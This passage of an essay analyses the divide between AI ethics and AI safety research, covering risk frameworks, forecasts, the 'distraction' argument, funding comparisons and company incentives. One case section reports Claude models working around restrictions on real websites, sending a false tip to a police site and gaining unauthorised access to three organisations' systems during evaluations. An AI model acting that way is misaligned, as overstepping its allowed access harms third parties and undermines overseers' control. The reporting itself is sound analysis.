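Some early papers tried to end the quarrel. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) proposed a different division, between people who develop AI out of intellectual interest and people who develop it to benefit society. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) kept the near-term and long-term groups but argued that each needs the other's work. Policies and collaborations set up for today's problems could affect how people handle much more powerful systems, and researchers who study today's problems could use the long-term group's forecasts and contingency plans.

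The first half of that argument depends on how well today's solutions carry over to more capable systems. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) agreed that methods for making self-driving cars safe might help with such systems, but warned that a method that works now and fails later could give people a false sense of security.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

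Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh connected two kinds of research. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that the harms themselves may be connected, because enough present harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. On this accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Climate change has a similar structure, with individually trivial emissions adding up to a serious problem. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, on which the danger is an abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence.

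Her main example is a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER", after its ingredients: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It takes place in 2040 and runs roughly as follows:

1. AI assistants and fake videos fill public debate with personalised falsehoods, until people no longer know which evidence to trust.
2. Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
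3. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves and lose confidence in their institutions.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and automated trading makes markets unstable.
5. A cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
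6. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

No machine in this story has the goal of destroying humanity. The blackout would be a disaster anywhere, but a society with trusted institutions and stable markets could probably repair the damage. In Bostrom's paperclip story, a single system can reach everything, and each resource it acquires makes it harder to stop. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends different safeguards for each danger. She wants international bodies to monitor the most advanced AI, as they monitor nuclear materials. She also wants a network of regulators in separate sectors to share data about smaller harms, as financial regulators do to detect threats to the whole banking system.

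One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread fast, but not that a collapse would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. In her scenario, most of the final destruction comes from wars, and she does not explain why the survivors could not rebuild.

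Her hypothesis is more convincing as an account of catastrophic risk, a weaker reading that she also allows. Even on that reading, it casts doubt on Hinton's 2023 remark that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own, because a country in which nobody believes official warnings would also be worse at stopping a decisive catastrophe.

### Attempts at a common framework

If present harms can grow into catastrophes, it seems odd to study them in separate fields. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) proposes that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or deploying AI systems. This definition would include work on bias and privacy. The paper compares it with two narrower definitions, one limited to catastrophes from future systems and the other to the methods of safety engineering.

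They judge each definition by whether it explains what existing safety research has in common and whether using it would help reduce harm. The catastrophic definition does badly on the first test because most technical safety research consists of experiments on current models, and much of it applies to small harms as well as large ones. For example, language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training data contained similar text. The engineering definition would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would tend to seek power, as well as proposals to license the largest models.

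On the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a field will do better if it chooses projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent than if it rules some out in advance. They answer the worry that catastrophes would then get less attention by saying that work on preventing them would lose only its automatic priority. They say this work would still come first if it were likely to prevent the most harm, but they suspect it would not.

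This argument is sound if researchers can estimate how much harm a project will prevent. If they tend to underestimate unfamiliar dangers, a field that reserves some of its effort for catastrophes might prevent more harm overall. The definition also often excludes questions in AI ethics about legitimate power and about justice for people AI has already harmed, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept. Gebru might reasonably feel that a merger on these terms would omit some of what she cares about most. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical suggestions are easier to accept, for example that the two groups publish at the same conferences and that companies stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

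Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher suggested in 2023 that both sides should borrow from ordinary risk management. A company lists its risks and places each on a grid by likelihood and impact. It can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it on to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. On their tentative grid, runaway AI has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while bias has an extremely high likelihood and a lower impact. A chemical company can prevent spills this year while preparing for its whole business to become obsolete, and they think governments could treat AI the same way.

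Sætra and Danaher recognise that the grid will not satisfy everyone. Some critics think that choosing which risks to measure is itself a political act, and those who trace the fear of extinction to eugenics are unlikely to work on the grid with the people they accuse. So Sætra and Danaher ask both sides to separate the size of a risk from the political effects of talking about it, such as whether one concern displaces another.

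That separation is useful, but the grid provides no way to estimate how likely runaway AI is. Someone who puts the chance at 10% and someone who puts it at one in a million will place it in different squares and want different policies. The grid also places each risk separately, whereas in Kasirzadeh's scenario the danger comes from how risks combine. Sætra and Danaher do ask managers to consider risks as a whole, but a list of separate likelihoods would not show which combinations are dangerous.

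Another approach is to cooperate without settling the argument. In *Bridging the gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas recommended an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for an agreement between people who support the same action for different reasons. For example, two legislators could vote for independent testing of AI models, one because she fears discrimination and the other because he fears an AI takeover.

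### Five cases

Five examples show how poorly the two labels describe real harms.

| Case | When | Kind of system | Certainty | Size | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits algorithm | From 2013, with lasting effects | Simple risk-scoring program | Well established | Tens of thousands of families | Poor families, many of them immigrants |
| Chatbot and a vulnerable teenager | Now | Current chatbots | Deaths certain, the chatbot's role disputed | One life per case, with many people exposed | Young people in distress and their families |
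| Autonomous weapons | Now and in future wars | From simple drones to advanced AI | Some use likely, mass use uncertain | From one death to mass killing | Soldiers and civilians in war zones |
| AI-found software flaws | Now | Recent language models | Flaws certain, most attacks hypothetical | From nothing to a failed power grid | Anyone who relies on unrepaired software |
| Claude's actions on real websites | 2026 | Current models, including a small one | Documented | Minimal so far | Website operators and the public |

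The Dutch case is "near-term" by most definitions. The tax authority used a program to choose which childcare-benefit claims to check for fraud, and it gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. Officials wrongly demanded money from tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. But some families lost their homes or custody of their children, and those children may feel the effects for the rest of their lives.

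In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. The company denied responsibility, but had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The case concerns both AI safety, where systems that stop behaving as their makers intend are a central problem, and AI ethics, which puts victims such as a child in distress first. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that was about 1.2 million people a week, so even a rare failure could affect many of them.

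Prunkl and Whittlestone found that researchers usually class autonomous weapons as a near-term issue, although these weapons could kill on a very large scale. Drones could do this without general intelligence if they were able to find targets and cheap enough for an army to buy thousands. In this case, the size of the harm depends little on how advanced the system is.

Finding a software flaw can do good or harm, because a company can use the discovery to repair the flaw and a criminal can use it to break in. By mid-November, people had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so when the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too.

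Anthropic described the last case on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and everyday work inside the company, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

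Anthropic had already disclosed worse breaches. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Axios, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

The false tip is the smallest harm in the table. But it involved a model working around restrictions, which safety researchers have warned about for years as a "long-term" risk. The tip's importance depends on whether more capable models will do the same when they can cause more damage.

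### When "long-term" means a few years

In 2020 it was reasonable to call losing control of AI a distant prospect. Critch and Krueger wrote that year that existing systems were too limited to pose an existential risk. They cited a 2016 survey in which AI researchers, taken together, gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. The same year, the researcher Ajeya Cotra published the most detailed forecast of the period, with a median date for transformative AI about three decades away.

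By 2024 many forecasts had fallen to less than ten years. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposed dropping the term "long-term" because it was a confusing label for something that many leading experts thought might happen within the decade.

Forecasts have shortened again since then. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Most people in the AI safety community still expect the extreme dangers to be a few years away, and many other experts dispute the premises.

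METR's figures are a large part of the reason for the alarm. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate the longest horizon would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

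AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI helps with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. After reading the report, the researcher Tom Davidson moved strongly towards shorter forecasts. But in *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he became only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating once AI had automated the research, because a shortage of computing power could still slow it.

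The tasks in METR's tests are tidier than most work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a time horizon of a few hours instead of 27. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such figures to argue that popular forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real workplaces, and that the gap is growing.

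Naam's criticism gives good reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive next year, but little reason to return to the old timescale. OpenAI's success rate on those tasks had been only 23% in March, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35% over the same seven months. The term "loss of control" implies no date, but calling the risk "long-term" adds a forecast that many researchers in the field now reject.

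## Does talk of extinction take attention and money from present harms?

If AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years, the people trying to prevent one need attention and money now, and so do the people working on harms AI already causes. Critics have complained since at least 2016 that concern about the more dramatic danger draws attention and money away from present harms. This distraction argument is a claim about cause and effect, but for years people asserted or denied it with hardly any evidence.

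### The steps of the argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from editorials, interviews and blog posts. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation.
- Companies steer public discussion towards the future.
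- Politicians write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

If talk of existential risk has these effects, the argument goes, it distracts from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each alleged effect is real, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take attention or money from present harms. Investment in generative AI, for example, rose nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than warnings of doom. Companies also attend to present harms that embarrass them. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, the chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. They are not neutral, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised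 the 2023 pause letter, but readers can check their reasoning.

Their reconstruction makes the argument easier to refute than it needs to be, because all four effects concern investors, companies or lawmakers. A critic could give up all four and still defend a simpler version:

1. Attention, money and researchers' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction increases the share of them that goes to extinction risk.
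3. Some of that increase would otherwise have gone to present harms.
4. The present harms needed it more.

Few people would dispute the first two steps. The third is an empirical question without an obvious answer, because the extra attention to extinction could come from football or tax policy rather than from present harms. Worry about one danger from AI may even make people more alert to others. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, a developer could spend money on removing biased and toxic text from its training data, which might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

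The fourth step is a judgement about the size of the risks, so anyone who calls talk of extinction a "distraction" is assuming part of what the two sides disagree about.

The third step can also hold for some resources but not others. A person can start to worry about extinction without worrying any less about deepfakes, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page, and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, makes a similar distinction between individual opinions and the coalitions that influence policy. He used to accept the distraction argument, but said in 2025 that he had been wrong. In his view, the safety and ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they are reluctant to work together.

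### An experiment with headlines

The best evidence concerns individual opinions. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi report three online experiments that they ran between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three studies, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance.

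They put participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines: one group read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

Participants then rated statements about each kind of outcome. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it. They realised that this "capability" question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three questions.

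The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction argument were right about public concern, the same headlines should also have lowered the ratings of present harms. The table shows those ratings.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
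|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

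A P value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if P is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and that many tests will produce some low P values by luck.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one of them is significant. The exception is in Study 2, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted P value of 0.051 is so close to the threshold that missing it is a poor reason to ignore the result. A stronger reason to doubt it is that more people answered the same question in Study 3, and their ratings rose slightly. The published figures imply that the true effect in Study 3 probably lies between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a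 fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely. Study 3 should also be less noisy, because its participants rated every statement about present harms, while those in Study 2 rated only one, chosen at random.

Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of the two about the same. This is odd, because a catastrophe for all of humanity would clearly have more impact than biased decisions or misinformation. Many participants may have been expressing general concern instead of estimating how bad each outcome would be.

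The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not immediately make people stop caring about bias. They can't show what years of such coverage would do, because each participant read five headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could give both extinction and misinformation the highest score, whereas a legislator with limited time has to prioritize. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank outcomes, which does force a choice, and to sign a petition for responsible AI, but the published conclusion relies on the separate ratings.

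The control group read nothing, but in ordinary life a story about extinction often replaces another story. To measure the effect of that, we would compare people who read about extinction with people who read about bias.

Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people can worry about only so much. Matthew Sisco, Elke Weber and colleagues tested it during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that as the pandemic spread, people paid less attention to climate change but did not become less worried about it. If AI is similar, Hoes and Gilardi could be right that talk of extinction doesn't make people less concerned about present harms, and the critics could still be right that it takes attention from them.

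### What campaigners learned about persuasion

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) forced people to choose between messages about AI. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

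Messages about jobs did best on average, followed closely by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and ranked only fourth of six even among 18- to 24-year-olds. Wording explains part of the results, since one odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Each theme had only three messages, so another writer's versions might have produced a somewhat different order.

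All four researchers have ties to campaigning or advocacy. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to make the public care more about AI's risks. Their co-authors work at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They believe the danger of extinction is real and want public pressure for regulation. Their paper is market research for a strategy they already favoured, reaching people through everyday concerns. Their advice against talking about extinction is still informative, because they fear it themselves.

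If they are right, warnings of extinction win less public support than warnings about present harms. But a campaign that followed their advice could use stories about harmed children to build support for rules about the most advanced models, and those rules might do little for children. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, warn of this kind of "superficial co-optation", in which one community borrows the other's concerns without changing its own priorities. Parents who signed a petition because of a teenager's suicide could reasonably feel cheated if the resulting law covered only bioweapons and runaway AI.

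### Searches, followers and a summit agenda

The evidence about the media is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues argue that present harms have kept their share of attention, relying largely on indicators that Grunewald collected in late 2023, after that spring's letters had put extinction in the news.

Google searches for AI ethics organisations and their leaders mostly held steady or rose after the letters. Several prominent critics, including Emily Bender, gained Twitter followers faster than before. But ChatGPT had raised interest in AI generally, which could have hidden a real diversion of attention. Grunewald also used a statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI to estimate how interest in existential risk affected searches for 14 other topics. For most topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. It was moderately negative for copyright and moderately positive for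 the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's organisation. The estimates rely on the assumption that nothing except general interest in AI influenced both kinds of search, which Grunewald admitted was probably false.

He did find one sign of crowding out at the Bletchley Park summit, where three of the four round tables on risks were about dangers related to existential risk and one was about threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. A summit has a fixed number of hours, so an extra session on one subject means one fewer on another. The British organisers replied that existing international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms. That division of work is reasonable if the other bodies have similar influence, but few of them could bring together so many heads of government and company leaders.

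Trippenbach and colleagues report that very few people have searched for "AI extinction" at any time since ChatGPT appeared. Hardly anyone searched for "AI regulation" either until late August 2025, when the press covered Adam Raine's suicide. But searches measure readers' curiosity rather than press coverage. A direct test would be to count the articles on each subject and check whether stories about bias or surveillance made up a smaller share of AI coverage in the weeks when extinction was prominent.

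### Who pays for what

Nobody has comparable funding figures for the two fields. The best list of AI safety funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a website that helps donors fund projects. The bulletin, updated on 1 November, covers 13 funders, and its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Most of this comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

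The largest recent commitment on the other side is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations launched in October 2025. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, they will spend $500 million over five years on democracy, education, culture, work and security. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) reports that they aim to loosen wealthy developers' hold over the technology.

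| Source of money | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | Public grants from its AI fund and a fund for global catastrophic risks | $409 million |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Planned spending on catastrophic risks, including some unrelated to AI | $1 billion |
| All 13 funders on Manifund's list, 2026 | Expected giving, with some money counted twice | $1.85 billion |
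| Humanity AI, yearly average | Pledges by ten foundations for AI and the public interest | $100 million |
| Humanity AI's shared fund, May 2026 | Money awarded or set aside for grants | $18 million |

On these figures, philanthropists will spend about 18 times as much on AI safety this year as Humanity AI's members have promised to spend in an average year. The true ratio between the two fields is probably smaller. Manifund warns that many of its numbers are best guesses and that some funders give to others on the list. Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2025, less than the $409 million in the table. Some of the same foundations also paid for work on present harms before Humanity AI existed. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1.1 million over two years, more per year than its previous grant.

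Humanity AI's total is also uncertain, because it includes grants that each foundation will make from its own budget, some of them for subjects such as the arts that are not mainly about preventing harm. The shared fund is far smaller. Cummings (2026), in *10 of the Biggest U.S. Foundations Just Pooled $18 Million*, reports that by May it had awarded $8 million to 12 organisations and kept $10 million for an open call. DAIR and the AI Now Institute received $500,000 each, according to Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good*. Coefficient's programme for founders of new AI safety organisations offers at least $200,000 to those just starting out and more than $200 million to the largest.

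Both totals leave out spending by governments, universities and companies. A data protection authority that fines a company for misusing personal data is working on present harms, and so is a bank that checks its lending software for racial bias, but neither appears in a list of foundation grants. Companies' internal safety teams don't appear there either.

Even if the ratio were accurate, it wouldn't show that concern about extinction took money from present harms, because we'd need to know what the donors would have done otherwise. Coefficient grew out of a partnership with GiveWell, which looks for the charities that help poor people most cheaply, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. Its total giving in 2025 was around $1 billion, according to a note in a LessWrong version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, so AI and other catastrophic risks accounted for roughly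 two-fifths. If Moskovitz and Tuna lost interest in AI safety, they would probably give more to global health or farm animals, not to DAIR, so people who need malaria nets may have the strongest complaint about distraction.

Diversion is more plausible where one funder supports both kinds of work. The OpenAI Foundation has a single programme that includes engineered diseases, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million this year, and spending more on one of these areas could well leave less for another. The foundation said in June that it was finalising grants, but it had not published them as of 1 November, so outsiders cannot see how it divides the money. Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which could be worth tens of billions of dollars. Most of that money has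 not yet gone to any cause, so arguments about priorities could still affect where it goes.

### Where researchers go

Roytburg and Miller describe the distraction argument as a dispute about talent as well as funding and attention. On this view, focusing on unlikely catastrophes produces "deferred justice", in which people suffering now must wait until someone has dealt with a speculative danger.

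Their count of papers suggests that safety and ethics are not simply dividing a fixed number of researchers between them. They classed only 6,442 of the 102,329 papers at the conferences they studied, about 6%, as safety or ethics, with 2,874 using only safety vocabulary and 2,959 using only ethics vocabulary. Because the other 94% were about neither, a new safety researcher is more likely to have come from the rest of AI than from ethics, unless people who care about AI's effects on society are unusually likely to consider both fields.

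Roytburg and Miller also warn that links between the two communities depend on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. However, the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration comes from the structure of AI research in general, where a few senior people co-author many papers.

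Much AI safety research addresses problems other than extinction. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, that they had found by November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as mislabelled training examples or corrupted images. Other papers covered ways to protect AI systems from attackers or explain their decisions. Papers that directly discussed existential risk were part of the smallest category. Much of the research they reviewed already benefits hospitals that use AI to read scans.

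The search method partly explains this result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", which would pick up papers by many engineers who have never considered themselves part of the AI safety community. They left out online forums such as LessWrong and most papers that had not been peer-reviewed, although people worried about extinction publish much of their work there. The review shows that "AI safety" is a broad label, but we can learn little from it about what Coefficient's grants pay for.

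In the 2026 study, the same two researchers compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, this time including work from 35 prominent safety laboratories and institutes. Some subjects were studied almost entirely in one field. For example, ethics researchers studied how employers use algorithms to manage workers and how people can challenge an automated decision, while safety researchers studied AI systems that improve themselves or secretly cooperate with each other. Researchers in both fields worried about opaque models, unreliable tests and weak regulation.

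The study also measured how similar the papers' titles and abstracts were in meaning. Over the years, safety papers became more like the average ethics paper, but ethics papers did not move towards safety. If talk of extinction were drawing ethics researchers away from their usual subjects, we would expect ethics papers to become more like safety papers. But AI writing tools may have made everyone's abstracts sound more alike. The comparison also misses anyone who left the field, because the ethics papers all came from two ethics conferences. Someone who gave up studying facial recognition to work on AI takeover would drop out of the ethics group and appear in the safety group.

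People at the start of their careers are the most likely to be diverted from work on present harms. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) how the safety community attracts and keeps members through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student interested in the ethical consequences of technology. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, and decides to work on risks from AI. She then takes a job at a company that builds large language models, and in her spare time reads safety research on the community's forums.

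A student like her could easily have gone into AI ethics if she had met a different group first. Ahmed and colleagues did not set out to count such people and chose not to examine the ethics community in depth, so their study can't show how the two communities' recruitment compares. Safety groups have had more money for recruitment. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund paid for many of the organisations and projects that spread these ideas, until his company went bankrupt that November. Coefficient now funds training, mentoring, student groups and career advice. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk have built their own intellectual world outside universities. A graduate who wants to study surveillance is more likely to need an academic job, and there are few of those.

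### Why growth on both sides settles little

Defenders of work on existential risk often point out that AI ethics has grown too. Its organisations have won new grants. Foundations promised over $200 million for AI and the public interest in November 2023, and Humanity AI's $500 million followed. This rules out the crudest version of the distraction argument, in which work on existential risk gets plenty of money and AI ethics gets almost none.

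Growth in funding for both fields doesn't rule out the possibility that talk of extinction took money from present harms. Suppose that spending on present harms rose from $50 million to $100 million a year, but would have reached $150 million if nobody had talked about extinction. Work on present harms would then have lost $50 million a year. Talk of extinction could also have increased the funding. Without it, foundations might have taken less interest in AI, and spending on present harms might have stopped at $75 million. Actual spending would be the same in both cases, so the totals can't show whether the warnings reduced or increased funding for present harms.

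The surge of interest in AI since ChatGPT makes that missing amount hard to estimate, because it would have helped both fields grow anyway. Bankman-Fried's bankruptcy might have been a useful natural experiment if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT less than three weeks later. The bankruptcy suddenly took money away from AI safety for reasons unrelated to AI, so if safety had been drawing people away from ethics, more of them should have gone into ethics afterwards. But nobody can separate that effect from ChatGPT's.

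Grant decisions offer a better comparison. Coefficient used to pay people to move into careers related to AI safety, and the training organisation BlueDot Impact took over the programme in September 2026. Some applicants must have narrowly won a grant and others narrowly missed one. These two groups should be very similar, so a researcher could compare what they were doing two years later. AI safety would be taking people away from work on present harms if many of the unsuccessful applicants were working on discrimination, surveillance or labour conditions and few of the successful ones were, but not if the unsuccessful applicants mostly had unrelated jobs, such as writing software for banks.

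The same method could work for money. Funders that support both kinds of work could publish the proposals they almost accepted and the ones they chose instead. Researchers could ask donors who support only one kind where their last grant would have gone if they had never heard of existential risk. People are not always good at answering such questions, but their answers would be better evidence than more figures showing that funding for both kinds of work has risen.

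## Do warnings of catastrophe serve AI companies?

Even if talk of extinction takes no money from present harms, it might still make money for AI companies, whose own executives do some of the talking. In 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and Anthropic went on building more powerful models. Critics argue that such warnings help the companies in four ways:

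- They advertise the power of a company's products.
- They win rules that keep out rivals or let companies police themselves.
- They draw blame away from harm that companies already do, so that companies avoid paying for it.
- They turn "safety" into a label that makes building a dangerous technology look responsible.

One of these claims can be true and another false. For example, a law requiring a licence for every powerful model might protect a large company from competitors but also expose it to more lawsuits.

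### Fear as advertising

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their book *The AI Con* (2025) that people who promise an AI utopia and people who warn of AI doom both exaggerate what the technology can do. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, made a similar argument in its 2025 chapter on AGI. In its view, warnings of extinction make flawed systems look all-powerful, encourage more people to use them, and strengthen the belief that America is in an arms race with China.

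Gebru suspects a more deliberate strategy. In her interview with Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, she says the executives' coded message is that AI will bring utopia if they control it and an apocalypse if they don't. She thinks they intensified this message because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts, but she then says they are using it as an excuse not to sell shares. If the warnings would look self-serving whether or not the companies sold shares, neither outcome is evidence of the motive.

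Better evidence would be customers or investors who spent more because of a warning. Anthropic's Mythos model comes closest. The company restricted access to it because it was so good at hacking, and by June 2026 the National Security Agency was reportedly using it for offensive operations, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A spy agency can learn from a warning that a model can break into computers that the model would be useful to it.

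Most of the other evidence concerns promises. Maréchal points out that SpaceX, now worth more than $2 trillion, told investors that AGI was close, which could attract them without any mention of extinction. In the AI Now Institute's own historical example, the Reagan administration also needed no warning of extinction to spend $1 billion on a failed AI research programme in the 1980s. It hoped for new military capabilities and feared Japanese competition.

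If the warnings are meant as advertising to the general public, they are working badly. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll from the 2026 midterm elections called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Electricity bills and pollution probably explain much of this. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a poll which found that voters also want the next president to support an AI slowdown.

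The AI Now Institute also thought the warnings were misleading because current methods were unlikely to produce AGI. It cited a survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers doubted that scaling up those methods would be enough. This argument seemed stronger in 2025 than it does now. And a model that breaks out of its test environment and attacks another company is dangerous whether or not it counts as AGI.

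### Rules and rivals

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often want regulation because it keeps out competitors. If a new AI law cost every developer $5 million a year, it would take 1% of the revenue of a company with $500 million in sales, but half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million in sales.

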